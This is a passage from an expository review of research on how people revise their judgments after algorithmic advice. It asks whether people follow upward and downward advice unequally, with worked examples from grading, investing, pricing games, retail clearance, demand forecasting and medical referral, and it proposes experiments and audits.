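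However, this reasoning fits the comments better than the grades. It implies that teachers should correct a lenient algorithm more than a lenient colleague, but the difference was small enough that it could easily be chance. The checklist also gave teachers everything they needed to work out the fair grade, so neither suggestion required tacit knowledge. If asymmetry depends on the need for tacit knowledge, it should be stronger for an essay than for five answers already marked right or wrong. Consistent with this, the label's effect on harsh grades was significant among humanities teachers (0.53 points) but not among science and mathematics teachers, though differences between such subgroups are uncertain.

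Younger teachers, those with postgraduate degrees and those who considered themselves good with technology also deferred significantly more to a harsh algorithm than to a harsh colleague. Familiarity with technology therefore did not protect teachers from this error. The teachers as a whole were nevertheless slightly unwilling to let AI grade their students.

### Advice to take more risk or less

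If loss aversion gave cautious financial advice a general advantage, people should also move further toward a low-risk portfolio than toward a high-risk one. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked 400 employed adults in South Korea to divide a hypothetical pension balance among 11 investment products. Each participant then saw one of two AI-generated portfolios, chosen at random, and could revise their own. One portfolio was aggressive, with 30% in a very risky product, and the other was more cautious and spread over more products. Participants did not know that different AI models had produced the two portfolios.

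Of the 400 participants, 81% revised their portfolios, and 95% of those moved toward the one the AI had recommended. Choi and colleagues calculated the weight on advice by counting only the part of each revision that pointed toward the recommended portfolio. The average weight was 0.51 among people who revised, and 0.41 when people who made no change counted as zero.

Choi and colleagues detected no difference in how closely people followed the aggressive and cautious portfolios. When the recommendation came without an explanation, the distance to the recommended portfolio fell by 0.021 less for the cautious one, with a standard error of the same size. The average fall was 0.11. The experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 0.06 or more, so it rules out a large asymmetry but not a moderate one.

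Measured by expected return, the published averages show no sign of a stronger pull toward caution. Participants' first portfolios had an average expected return of about 4.5% a year, roughly halfway between the cautious recommendation (2.9%) and the aggressive one (6.0%). After seeing the aggressive portfolio, people raised their expected return by about 0.61 points, or 41% of the average gap. After seeing the cautious one, they lowered it by about 0.60 points, or 38% of the gap. These shares are ratios of averages, and chance alone could produce a difference between them of up to 20 percentage points in either direction.

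These results count against the idea that people always prefer cautious financial advice. They are weaker evidence about loss aversion, because participants could not lose their own money. Each participant received a bonus of between 500 and 30,000 won, depending on the simulated performance of their portfolio. The participants were also ordinary employees, and fear of loss may affect professional investors differently.

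The pension task also gave people no verdict that an investment was bad or should be rejected, and they could adopt part of either portfolio. On ICObench, a low AI rating could persuade an expert that a project did not deserve further attention. If negative advice gains its influence this way, it should matter most when people are screening many options and least when they are adjusting an existing plan.

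### Low numbers or warnings

The pull on investors is "downward" because ICObench rates quality, which gives bad projects low numbers. If it had rated risk of failure instead, bad projects would have had high numbers, and the experts' same reliance on the AI's negative verdicts would have appeared as a stronger upward pull. "Warning" and "encouragement" therefore describe the investment results better than "down" and "up". They also fit the family doctors, who changed their referral decisions more readily after high cancer scores.

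The other results fit those words less well. A harsh grade is a negative verdict on a student's work, but it doesn't warn the teacher of anything. The teachers also showed no clear sign of responding more to harsh suggestions than to lenient ones, though they appeared to trust harsh suggestions more from an algorithm than from a colleague. In the pension experiment, people could read the cautious portfolio as a warning about risk or the aggressive one as a warning about low returns, and they followed both about equally.

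An experiment could test the two descriptions by showing investment experts the same AI verdicts, with half seeing each project's chance of success and half its chance of failure. A project shown to one group as 20% likely to succeed would be shown to the other as 80% likely to fail. Each expert would first give their own estimate on the scale used in their group. If experts respond most to warnings, they should move more toward lower scores when shown chances of success and more toward higher scores when shown chances of failure. If high numbers have an influence of their own, the upward pull should be stronger relative to the downward pull in both groups than warnings alone would make it.

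## Sellers and planners: recommended prices and demand forecasts

A seller could read a high recommended price as either a warning or encouragement. Charging more earns the seller more on each sale but drives away some customers, and how many leave depends partly on what rivals charge. If rivals see recommendations too, the seller also has to guess how they will respond.

Rebholz, Uphoff and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Advice as a Strategic Signal on Competitive Markets*, studied this with a Bertrand game, a simple model of competition in which the cheapest seller takes the whole market. In each of ten rounds, three participants chose a price from 10 to 100. Whoever chose the lowest price earned that amount, or split it if tied, and the others earned nothing. If the others charge 40, a seller who charges 39 wins, and the same undercutting works at any price above 10. Everyone charging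 10 is the game's only Nash equilibrium, where nobody can gain by changing only their own choice.

The 107 participants faced new rivals every round. About a third saw no advice, about a third saw individual recommended prices, and about a third saw a recommended price that their rivals also saw. The recommendations were random numbers averaging 55, far above the equilibrium price, but participants believed that an algorithm trained on past data had produced them.

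Prices started 6.8 points higher with individual recommendations than without advice, which was only just significant in a one-sided test (p = 0.048), and about a point lower with shared recommendations. They then fell by about 2.3 points a round with individual recommendations and 1.8 with shared ones, and fitted curves levelled off at about 20 and 17 respectively. Participants without advice kept charging about 33 on average, mainly because a few posted very high prices, hoping others would follow. The inflated recommendations therefore raised prices only briefly, if at all, and the advised groups later charged less than the group without advice.

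### A recommended price as a ceiling

Participants rarely charged more than the recommended price. They did so in 3.6% of choices with individual recommendations (about 13 of 360) and 2.6% with shared ones (about 9 of 350). To estimate how often this would happen if participants ignored the advice, Rebholz and colleagues randomly reassigned the recommendations to different rounds, which raised the rates to 10.8% and 6.1%. They concluded that the recommendation served as a soft upper limit.

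People may weight upward and downward advice unequally, closing more of the gap between their estimate and the advice in one direction than in the other. A ceiling creates a different asymmetry by limiting how high their final estimate can go. The table compares a pure ceiling with weights of 0.5 on upward advice and 0.3 on downward advice.

| Seller's own price | Recommended price | Final price with a ceiling | Final price with unequal weights |
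|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 55 | 30 | 42.5 |
| 70 | 55 | 55 | 65.5 |

The ceiling doesn't affect the seller with the lower price and brings the one with the higher price all the way down, so the weights are 0 upward and 1 downward. But a recommendation could also pull low prices up while capping high ones, and counting the prices above it would not reveal the upward pull. A seller who rises to 54 would be counted the same as one who stays at 30, because both are below 55. The participants gave no price before seeing the recommendation, so nobody can calculate their actual weights.

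Sellers can also have a reason to treat a recommended price as a ceiling without trusting the algorithm. If a seller expects a rival to charge the recommended 55, the best reply is 54, even if the seller thinks 55 is a foolish price. In a medical or legal estimate, by contrast, the right answer does not depend on how other people respond to the score.

This strategic explanation predicts that sellers will exceed shared recommendations less often than individual ones, because sellers who share a recommendation know exactly what price to undercut. The results lean the other way. Participants exceeded individual recommendations about a third as often as chance would predict, and shared ones about two fifths as often. Rebholz and colleagues suggest that people may trust individual advice more or feel that it belongs to them. The low counts are also only indirect evidence that sellers treat the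 recommendation as a limit. Someone who always charged 80% of the recommended price would never exceed it, even if they didn't see it as a limit.

### When the low number raises prices

In the second experiment, 129 participants chose how much to produce instead of what to charge. In this Cournot game, the market price falls as the three firms' total output rises. Each firm produces 24.75 units at the equilibrium, but all three would earn more if each produced 16.5. One group received no advice. A second group received individual recommendations and a third received shared ones, both based on the most profitable response to their rivals' last choices. A fourth group received individual recommendations 8.25 units lower than that response.

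Over 25 rounds, output in the group with lowered recommendations fell to about 21 units on the fitted line, compared with about 25 to 28 in the other groups. That group also finished with the highest profits, about 710 a round on the fitted line, compared with 613 at the equilibrium. Because the recommendations were for output, lowering them led to higher market prices.

Participants may have followed this advice more closely than their distance from 16.5 suggests. The algorithm recommended producing 8.25 units less than the best response to rivals' output, so its recommendation rose when rivals produced less. If all three firms always followed the advice exactly, they would average 20.6 units each, close to where the group finished.

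The biased advice probably lasted in the Cournot game but faded in the Bertrand game because a poor choice loses much less profit in the Cournot game. A Cournot firm that produces 20.6 units while its rivals produce 24.75 gives up less than 3% of its profit, whereas a Bertrand seller who charges one point more than the cheapest rival earns nothing. No group received recommendations that were too high throughout the Cournot game, so the experiment does not show whether people follow advice to produce less more readily than advice to produce more.

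Rebholz and colleagues connect their results to RealPage, a company whose software recommended rents to many large US landlords. The US Department of Justice has alleged that the software helped landlords raise rents together without having to agree on them directly.

### Price rises and cuts at hotels

Hotel managers appear to treat recommended price rises and cuts almost the same way. Garcia, Tolvanen and Wagner (2023), in *Strategic Responses to Algorithmic Recommendations*, analysed about 14 months of room prices at nine hotels that paid a company for price recommendations. The hotels were mostly family-run, with about 50 rooms each. Managers could copy a recommendation with one click or take longer to set a price by hand.

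The comparison used about two million daily observations in which the room's price had last matched the recommendation, so any gap between the two came from a later change in the recommendation.

| | Recommended rise | Recommended cut |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in the daily chance of a price change, per 1% of recommended change | 16.5% | 16.1% |
| Share of price changes that copied the recommendation | 94.1% | 94.4% |

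When managers set prices by hand, they changed them by about 73% as much as the recommendation had changed, and the figure was similar for rises and cuts. The main obstacle seems to have been the effort of changing a price, which is the same in either direction. Managers changed a room's price about once every 35 days, while the recommendation changed about once a week. Garcia and colleagues argue that the company exaggerates its recommendations in both directions to get managers to act, and they estimate the exaggeration at about 20%.

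The hotels' incentives were also fairly balanced, because pricing too high leaves rooms empty and pricing too low earns less per room. None of the hotels was next to another client of the company, so managers had less reason to think about how a neighbor would respond to the same software.

This is good evidence that these managers did not generally favor price rises over cuts or the reverse, although nine hotels are a small sample, however many prices they set. It is weaker evidence about how much weight they gave the advice, because the old price may not be the price the manager now thinks is right. Suppose a room costs €100, the manager thinks it should cost €120, and the algorithm recommends €110. A manager who copies the recommendation raises the price but also moves down from their own estimate.

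### Clearance prices at Zara

When managers at the clothing retailer Zara departed from recommended prices, they mostly charged less. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca (2023), in *Believing in Analytics*, studied clearance sales in which a system recommended prices each week to maximise revenue and one manager in each country made the final decisions. The figures below are for the winter 2010 sale, in 56 countries.

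| Manager's decision | Countries with company-owned stores | Franchise countries |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the recommendation | 61.0% | 46.4% |
| Set a lower price | 22.6% | 38.5% |
| Set a higher price | 16.4% | 15.1% |

Zara's rules did not allow prices to rise during a clearance sale, so the study concerns how deeply managers cut prices. The rule also biases the comparison between prices set above and below the recommendation, because the system recommended no cut in at least half of all cases, and a manager who disagreed could then only go lower. All the prices set above the recommendation, about 16% of decisions, must have come from the remaining cases. So when the system did recommend a cut, managers made a smaller one or none at least 32% of the time. They also cut many prices that the system had recommended holding.

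These figures do not show whether managers resisted upward advice more than downward advice, because Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca could not observe the price each manager had in mind before seeing the recommendation. Suppose managers of company-owned stores wanted a price below the recommendation in 45% of cases and above it in 33%, and followed the recommendation half of the time in both situations. They would then set a lower price than recommended in 22.5% of cases and a higher one in 16.5%, almost exactly the observed figures, even though they treated upward and downward advice the same way.

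The managers' pay was proportional to revenue, so it does not explain their preference for lower prices. Before the system existed, they had cut prices whenever they expected stock to outlast the sale, and many seem to have kept doing so. In countries with company-owned stores, each additional week that stock would last made a departure from the recommendation 0.9 percentage points more likely. Leftover clothes are easier to notice than the revenue lost by selling them too cheaply, which has to be calculated. A pilot of the system had raised clearance revenue by 5.8%, so cutting prices further to clear stock probably cost Zara money.

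### Raising and lowering demand forecasts

Planners who decide how much stock a company needs often adjust a computer's demand forecast. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, examined more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies. Adjustments improved accuracy on average at three of the companies, but upward adjustments were much less likely to help than downward ones and more often in the wrong direction.

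The pattern also appears in larger datasets. *Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2024) combined about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. Adjustments improved accuracy for only just over half of the products. Upward adjustments were more likely to make the forecast worse, while downward adjustments usually improved it, especially large ones.

*Evaluating human behaviour in response to AI recommendations for judgemental forecasting* (Khosrowabadi, Hoberg and Imdahl, 2022) found much the same with AI forecasts. It used 30 million forecasts from a large European retailer, each for one product's sales in one store on one day. Large upward adjustments were more common than large downward ones but often inaccurate. According to *Trust the machine! Enhancing the cooperation of humans and AI*, a summary by KLU, the university where two of the researchers worked,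 planners changed about 5% of the forecasts, and only half of the changes helped. Planners often adjusted for weather or discounts that the AI had already taken into account.

Both research groups suggest that planners are too optimistic about sales. The distribution of demand may also contribute, at least for daily forecasts. Suppose a shop sells none of a product on 60% of days and five on the other 40%, for an average of two. If the system forecasts two, a planner who knows nothing more will get closer to actual sales on 60% of days by lowering the forecast to one, but on only 40% by raising it to three. Downward adjustments would then help more often than upward ones even if planners had no bias.

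Upward adjustments may also be common because a system's forecasts are too low. In *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?*, McKinley, Brau and colleagues (2026) report two laboratory experiments and about 575,000 observations from a retailer that switched from a traditional forecasting model to an AI one. Planners lowered forecasts that tended to be too high and raised those that tended to be too low. They reacted more strongly to errors when they believed the system was AI, and made smaller adjustments as the system improved.

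How far a planner departs from the system's forecast is a different measure from how far the planner moves toward it from an initial estimate. In each row below, the planner raises the system's forecast by 20 units, but the weight on advice varies because the planner's initial estimate varies.

| Planner's own forecast | System's forecast | Final forecast | Adjustment | Weight on advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
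| 120 | 100 | 120 | +20 | 0 / −20 = 0 |
| 140 | 100 | 120 | +20 | −20 / −40 = 0.5 |
| 200 | 100 | 120 | +20 | −80 / −100 = 0.8 |

All three planners received advice below their own estimates, and the third followed most of it, but a record of adjustments would show no difference between them.

### Accuracy and profit

A planner can reasonably raise a forecast even if this makes it less accurate. Suppose demand for a product is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 units, each missed sale costs £6 in profit, and each leftover unit costs £2. A forecast of 50 has the smallest average error, 25 units, but stocking 50 loses £100 on average. If the planner enters 75 and the shop stocks that amount, the average error rises to about 31 units, but the average loss falls to £75. For fresh food with a thin margin, a leftover unit could cost more than a missed sale, and the planner should then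 enter a figure below 50.

*Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* reports a field experiment at a chain selling spare parts, where profits were 4.92% higher on average when merchants could override the forecasts used by an inventory algorithm than when they could not. The effect depended partly on the product's profit margin, and better forecasts did not always mean higher profits. Upward adjustments that look like optimism in an accuracy study may therefore sometimes be a sensible way to avoid running out of stock. But many inventory systems already add spare stock for that purpose, so a planner who also raises the forecast counts the cost of missed sales twice.

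## Why direction might matter, and when it should

A planner who raises a demand forecast to avoid running out may expect higher demand, or may only want extra stock. In the other cases too, people may respond more to scores in one direction because they find those scores more believable, or because they fear one kind of mistake more than the other.

### When one mistake costs more

Suppose missing a cancer is 19 times as bad as an unnecessary referral. The expected harms of referring and not referring are then equal at a risk of 1 / (1 + 19), or 5%, so a doctor who weighs the two errors this way should refer anyone whose risk is higher.

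If the asymmetry arises because one mistake is worse than the other, people should respond more to advice that warns of the worse mistake, and about equally to both kinds of advice when the mistakes are equally bad. The family doctors fit this prediction. They considered missed cancers much worse than unnecessary referrals, and they changed their inclination to refer more readily after high scores than after low ones. The experts on ICObench also fit, though for them the worse mistake was overrating a project, since backing one that fails loses money while passing up a good one loses only a chance of profit. They followed the AI's low ratings more clearly than its high ones. Hotel managers, whose two kinds of pricing mistake were about equally costly, treated recommended price rises and cuts alike.

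The simulated experts in *The Value of AI Advice* also accept advice that a disease is present more readily than advice that it is absent when a miss is penalized three times as heavily as a false alarm. This behavior is an assumption of the simulation, so it isn't evidence about real experts.

The online predictions about defendants are harder to explain by one kind of error being worse than the other. Both kinds counted equally toward participants' bonuses, yet participants were influenced more by scores above their own estimates when the defendant was Black and by scores below them when the defendant was white. A difference between the errors that is the same for every defendant can't produce that pattern. Participants might have thought a mistaken release was worse when releasing some defendants than others, but that would itself be a racial bias.

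### Counting the cost twice

When a miss does more harm than a false alarm, that justifies a low decision threshold but not a higher estimate of the risk. A patient's 2% chance of cancer is still 2%, however terrible it would be to miss it. A doctor who raises the estimate out of caution and then applies a low threshold counts the harm of a miss twice.

Suppose a doctor's initial estimate is 8%, the score is 2%, and giving such a score a weight of 0.7 produces the most accurate estimate. The doctor's estimate should then fall to 3.8%. Referring the patient has an expected loss of 0.96 (0.962 × 1) and not referring has one of 0.72 (0.038 × 19), so the doctor should not refer. A doctor who distrusts low scores out of caution might give this one a weight of only 0.3. The estimate then falls only to 6.2%, which is above the 5% threshold, so the doctor refers the patient even though the threshold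 already accounts for the seriousness of a miss.

Double counting can have a large effect. If the doctor multiplies the odds of cancer by 19 to reflect how bad a miss is and then refers everyone whose inflated estimate is above 5%, the real threshold falls to about 0.3%. This is the right threshold for someone who thinks a miss is 361 (19 × 19) times as bad as a false alarm. Even doubling the odds lowers the real threshold from 5% to 2.6%.

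A doctor could avoid double counting by putting all of the caution into the estimate and referring patients whose estimate is above 50%. If the doctor multiplies the odds by 19, this means referring exactly the patients whose real risk is above 5%. But the inflated estimate would mislead anyone else who read it, such as a specialist deciding which patients to see first.

Some evidence suggests that people inflate probabilities when the event is severe. In *Severity influences categorical likelihood communications*, Liefgreen, Jenkins and colleagues (2024) gave weather forecasters in Southeast Asia the numerical probabilities of weather impacts and asked them to issue warnings on a grid with likelihood on one axis and severity on the other. In the main study, forecasters in Indonesia and Vietnam chose higher likelihood categories for severe impacts than for minor ones with the same probability,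 even though they could express severity on the other axis. The effect was not significant in Malaysia or the Philippines, but in all four countries, impacts that forecasters rated as more severe also tended to get higher likelihood ratings.

A forecaster might exaggerate on purpose to make the public act. *Unrealistic comparative optimism* describes an earlier experiment in which that motive was absent. People looked at a grid representing apples and estimated the chance that a farmer's daughter would pick a bad one at random. They gave higher estimates when the bad apples were fatally poisonous than when they were sour. Neither experiment involved revising an estimate after advice, so they support the idea that severity raises estimates, but they don't show that it makes people discount low scores.

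The family doctors' estimates show no clear sign of double counting, since they moved about equally far in both directions when the doctors' inclination to refer changed. But this comparison mostly leaves out the doctors who ignored a low score altogether, and they are the ones most likely to have let caution affect their estimates.

### Blame for ignoring a warning

A mistake may also harm the person who makes it. Someone who ignores a correct warning can look worse than someone who never had one. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports an experiment in which more than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors in hypothetical lawsuits, including one against a radiologist who had missed bleeding in a patient's brain. About 56% sided with the patient when the case did not mention AI, 50% when an AI had also missed the bleeding,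 and nearly 75% when the AI had found it.

Ignoring a correct warning therefore reduced support for the radiologist much more than sharing the AI's mistake increased it. If doctors anticipate this, they should respond more to warnings than to reassurance, especially when others will be able to see what the AI advised. The experiment did not test whether doctors anticipate this. It also included no radiologist who ordered needless tests against the AI's advice, so it does not show how much people blame a radiologist for ignoring reassurance.

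Blame also depends on what the AI recommended. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, described a doctor who accepted or rejected an AI's recommended dose of chemotherapy and whose patient then came to harm. When the AI had recommended the standard dose, Americans rated accepting its advice as more reasonable than rejecting it (5.45 against 4.74 on a seven-point scale). German physicians, who have great influence over such cases as court experts, gave similar ratings (6.03 against 5.31). When the AI had recommended an unusual dose, both groups rated accepting and rejecting it as about equally reasonable. By the same logic, if guidelines called for referring a patient, a low cancer score would give a doctor little protection for not referring, and a high score would make that decision even harder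 to defend.

Professional tennis gives unusually direct evidence that the personal consequences of a mistake can change decisions. *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2024) studies the introduction of Hawk-Eye, a camera system that can publicly overturn an official's call after a player challenges it. Officials don't see Hawk-Eye's assessment before they make the call, so trust in its advice can't affect their decision. Overturning an "out" call is more awkward than overturning an "in" call, because the umpire must then decide whether to replay the point or award it.

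For balls that landed up to 20 mm outside the line, the rate of mistaken "in" calls was 8.6 percentage points higher with Hawk-Eye review than without it. For balls up to 20 mm inside, the rate of mistaken "out" calls was 4.1 points lower. Tournaments did not adopt the system at random, and the estimates are less precise when Almog and colleagues compare the same tournaments before and after adoption. But officials also shifted their calls within matches, away from the kind of mistake that Hawk-Eye had just exposed.

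Fear of blame may explain why the Kentucky judges granted more lenient bail once they had a recommendation to point to. It explains the family doctors' behavior less convincingly, because their patients were invented and nobody could sue them. In their second experiment, Kostopoulou and colleagues also asked doctors how much referrals benefit or harm patients, the health system, and the doctor or practice. Perceived benefits to patients predicted referral most strongly, with a coefficient of 0.30, compared with 0.18 for benefits to the health system and 0.03 for benefits to the doctor or practice. The last coefficient was not significant, but a further test found the data inconclusive, so it is only weak evidence against the blame explanation. Doctors may also worry more about blame when their patients are real.

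### Doubts about what the algorithm can judge

Under the tacit-knowledge explanation of the ICObench results, people may trust an algorithm to find a fault but not to recognise quality. If so, the asymmetry should shrink when the adviser is human or when approval depends only on facts the algorithm can check, and it should not depend on which mistake has worse consequences. The absence of a similar asymmetry with human advice is consistent with this explanation but is not decisive. The results for family doctors fit it poorly, because the written cases contained little information that the program had not used, whether its score was high or low.

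People can also be wrong about which of an algorithm's verdicts to trust. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) showed 377 Americans 160 photographs each and asked them to estimate the chance that the person pictured was over 21. (DGP means "data-generating process", here whatever produces the AI's advice.) Participants then saw an AI's verdict, either "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and could revise their estimate. They left it unchanged 79% of the time.

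| Participant's first estimate | AI verdict | Average movement |
|---|---|---|
| 10% or lower | Over 21 | 29.2 points up |
| 90% or higher | Under 21 | 20.0 points down |
| Just below 50% | Over 21 | 8.0 points up |
| Just above 50% | Under 21 | 7.8 points down |

This looks like an upward pull among people with extreme first estimates, but Kovach and colleagues did not design the experiment to test direction. The advice contained no number, so the gap between estimate and advice is undefined, and so is the weight on advice. The researchers fitted one model in which people move part of the way toward a typical figure for each verdict. In that model, people moved 30% of the way to 85% after an "over" verdict and 23% of the way to 14% after an "under" verdict. The researchers did not test whether the two shares differed. As with the ICObench ratings, the direction also depends on the scale.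 If people had estimated the chance that the person was under 21, the pull would have been downward.

Unequal costs can't explain the difference, because participants earned the same for equal errors in either direction. Lower trust in the "under" verdicts might explain it. Participants thought the "under" verdicts were right about 60% of the time and the "over" verdicts about 68%. The actual figures were 80% and 73%.

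Half of the participants were shown figures that could lead to this mistake: the AI recognised 83% of the people over 21 but only 70% of those under 21. That makes the AI seem better at "over", but it also gave that verdict to 30% of the people under 21, which made the verdict less reliable. The other participants saw no such figures and still trusted the "under" verdicts less. If the AI's verdict is independent of what a participant sees in the photograph, then by Bayes' rule an "over" verdict should multiply the odds of being over 21 by 2.75 and an "under" verdict should divide them by 4, so participants should have moved further down than up.

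### Wishes and stereotypes

Motivated updating means giving more weight to news that one would like to be true. Doctors gave more weight to high cancer scores and investors to low ratings, which is the opposite of what motivated updating predicts. This is not surprising, since most of the evidence for it comes from people judging their own futures, and even that evidence is disputed. *Unrealistic comparative optimism* reports a test that avoided the flaws of the usual method and found no sign that people consider themselves safer than others.

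Stereotypes could have a similar effect by making a high risk score easier to believe about members of one group than another. People should then move more toward higher scores for one group and more toward lower scores for the other, even if the algorithm is equally accurate for both and mistakes are equally serious. The online predictions about defendants showed this reversal, although drift unrelated to the scores could also have produced it. The other explanations don't predict a reversal without a further assumption about race.

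### When unequal weights are right

A person who knows that their first estimates tend to be too low has a good reason to give more weight to upward advice. To find out how much more, we need a measure of error. With squared error, which penalises large mistakes heavily, the best fixed weight for upward advice is

best weight = average of [(outcome − initial estimate) × (score − initial estimate)] / average of (score − initial estimate)²

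taken over the cases in which the score is above the initial estimate. The same calculation over the remaining cases gives the best weight for downward advice. The first bracket is how far the person should have moved, and the second is the gap. The best weight is therefore high when the outcome usually lies well toward the score, and low when it usually lies near the initial estimate.

Suppose an estate agent values four flats, sees an algorithm's valuations and later learns the sale prices. All figures are in thousands of pounds.

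| Flat | Initial estimate | Score | Sale price | Price − initial | Gap | Product | Gap squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 170 | 185 | 200 | +30 | +15 | 450 | 225 |
| B | 270 | 315 | 300 | +30 | +45 | 1,350 | 2,025 |
| C | 250 | 225 | 240 | −10 | −25 | 250 | 625 |
| D | 190 | 195 | 180 | −10 | +5 | −50 | 25 |

The agent's estimates are 10 too low on average, while the algorithm's errors cancel out. The advice is upward for flats A, B and D, where the best weight on it is 1,750 / 2,275, or 0.77. It is downward for flat C, where the best weight is 250 / 625, or 0.40. An agent who used a single weight for both directions would do best with 0.69, but the average squared error would be 155, compared with 138 for the two separate weights.

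The difference between the weights comes from the agent's bias. If every initial estimate were 10 higher, flat D would receive downward advice, and the best weight would be 0.64 in both directions. Four flats are far too few to estimate anyone's best weights in practice.

The students in the experiment by Jayles and colleagues fit this explanation, since their first answers were generally too low and they gave more weight to figures above their own. Whether they knew about their bias is unclear. The family doctors do not fit it, because Kostopoulou and colleagues found that they usually overestimated risk, so those who knew their own bias should have leaned toward the low scores.

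People who discover a bias may also correct their first estimates instead of changing how they weight advice. In Noti and Chen's experiment, about 2% of initial estimates were zero among participants who always saw the score, compared with 11% among those whose advice came from the learned policy. People who stop guessing too low no longer have that reason to favor upward advice.

The formula requires real outcomes, and the cancer experiments have none because the patients were invented. Using the QCancer score in place of the outcome would give a best weight of exactly 1 in both directions, whatever the doctors did. The defendants were real and their outcomes are known, so a researcher could use the public data to calculate the best weights and compare them with the weights people used.

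The best weights can also differ because the person already has some of the information the algorithm uses. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, model a person and an AI that share some of their evidence. Under squared error, the AI's advice is useful only to the extent that it reduces the uncertainty left after the person has used their own information. People who treat the advice as independent count the shared evidence twice, and can make worse decisions than they would have made alone.

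The model treats upward and downward advice the same, but one could overlap more than the other with what a person already knows. Suppose high cancer scores mostly reflect bleeding that the doctor has already considered, while low scores mostly reflect statistics about age that the doctor did not know. The doctor should then give more weight to the low scores than to the high ones.

### Reversing the costs

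These explanations are hard to tell apart in the cancer experiments because a high score is the larger number, a warning about the more serious mistake, and the advice that is safest to have followed. An experiment could separate the effect of the mistake's seriousness from the others by keeping the cases and gaps the same and reversing which mistake is more serious.

*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) uses a similar method with AI systems. Its prompts describe a fixed case and make a false negative 19, 9, 4 or 2 times as bad as a false positive, which puts the decision threshold at 5%, 10%, 20% or 33%. For people, the task should be one in which either mistake could plausibly be the worse one. Factory inspection suits this better than cancer screening, where nobody would believe that a missed case is trivial. Depending on the product, a factory might lose more by shipping a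 faulty batch of parts or by scrapping a good one. If shipping a faulty batch costs four times as much as scrapping a good one, the inspector should scrap any batch with more than a 20% chance of a fault. If the costs are reversed, the threshold is 80%.

Participants should give their initial estimates before they learn which mistake costs more. Otherwise, caution could already affect those estimates, and the gaps between estimates and scores would no longer match. After learning the costs, participants would see a score randomly placed above or below their estimate, then revise the estimate. A squared-error bonus for the estimates, separate from the payment for decisions, would make inflating the estimates unprofitable.

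| Explanation | Effect of reversing the costs on estimates | Effect on decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal costs, counted once | None | They change only as the new threshold requires |
| Unequal costs, counted twice | The stronger pull changes direction | They change more than the threshold requires |
| Fear of blame | Possibly none | They favor the costly mistake's warnings, more so if a supervisor will see the score |
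| Doubts about the algorithm, stereotypes or a known bias | Any asymmetry stays the same | They change only as the new threshold requires |

Some participants should give only estimates, while others also make decisions. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) does something similar with AI systems, recording a model's probability first without a decision and then alongside one. If participants who decide give different estimates from those who don't, the decision is affecting their beliefs. If the two groups' estimates match but the decisions don't follow from them, the participants who decide are misapplying the costs.

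The wording of the advice has to stay the same too. In *The impact of phrasing on advice-taking under gain and loss frames*, Chang (2025) had 38 students choose repeatedly between a green and a blue card, with advice from a computer-assigned adviser that was right 60% of the time. Advice to choose green either promised a reward for green or warned of a loss for blue. The students' choices matched the advice 78% of the time when it promised a reward and 70% when it warned of a loss. In a model of their choices, the advice had weights of 0.18 and 0.12, respectively.

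In a second experiment, with 39 students, positive wording had more weight when correct choices earned money. Negative wording had slightly more weight when wrong choices lost money, though choices showed no clear difference in that group. Chang did not test direction, since the students gave no initial estimate and both wordings recommended the same card. The negative wording also required an extra step, because it named the card to avoid. But the results suggest that describing a score as a warning in one group and as encouragement in the other could create an asymmetry by itself, so both groups should see the same plain number.

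The experiment does not need to be very large. If weights vary as much as the family doctors' did, and reversing the costs changes the asymmetry from 0.1 to −0.1, about 130 independent responses for each combination of direction and costs would give an 80% chance of detecting the change. If the asymmetry stayed the same, researchers would need more experiments to find out why. To test for doubts about the algorithm, they could label the same scores as human or algorithmic. To test for stereotypes, they could change the group a case belongs to. They could also tell people how far their past estimates had been too high or too low.

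## What designers can do

If half of the scores people see are 10 points above their own estimates and half are 10 points below, weights of 0.5 upward and 0.3 downward raise the average estimate by 1 point. When the weights don't depend on the size of the gap, the general formula is

average shift = (upward share × upward gap × upward weight) − (downward share × downward gap × downward weight)

where the shares are the fractions of all cases with upward and downward advice, and the gaps are average sizes.

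A 1-point shift can change many decisions. Suppose doctors see 1,000 patients and refer those above 30%. Their initial estimates range evenly from 20% to 40%. The scores are exactly right, and they are 10 points higher than the doctors' estimates for a random half of the patients and 10 points lower for the rest.

| | Rightly referred | Wrongly not referred | Needlessly referred | Total referred |
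|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before seeing the score | 250 | 250 | 250 | 500 |
| Weight of 0.4 in both directions | 350 | 150 | 150 | 500 |
| Weights of 0.5 upward and 0.3 downward | 375 | 125 | 175 | 550 |

With either set of weights, the scores reduce the number of wrong decisions from 500 to 300. With equal weights the two kinds of error balance, but with unequal weights the doctors refer 50 more patients than they should. A hospital that tested only the scores would miss these extra referrals, because the scores themselves are perfect. If the weights also differ by group, as they did for Black and white defendants, an accurate score can push decisions about the two groups in opposite directions.

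### Recording estimates and auditing movement

The most basic remedy is to ask people for an estimate before they see the score, then use the records to compare how far they move up and down. Asking first may itself help. When Green and Chen did so, the influence of upward scores differed less between Black and white defendants, though part of that change came from measuring influence differently.

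The result of an audit can depend on how it averages the weights. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* reports a forecasting game in which 69 participants saw advice labelled as coming from a company's AI, a personal AI assistant or a human expert. A regression that pooled all the responses, which gives more influence to large gaps between estimate and advice, put the weight at 0.65 for the company's AI and 0.55 for each of the other two. Averaging each participant's own weights, and leaving out gaps under 5 units, put the company's AI lowest, at 0.38, compared with 0.41 for the personal assistant and 0.44 for the human expert. These differences between sources are small compared with their margins of error, but the two methods could also disagree in an audit comparing upward and downward advice, so the auditor should report both measures.

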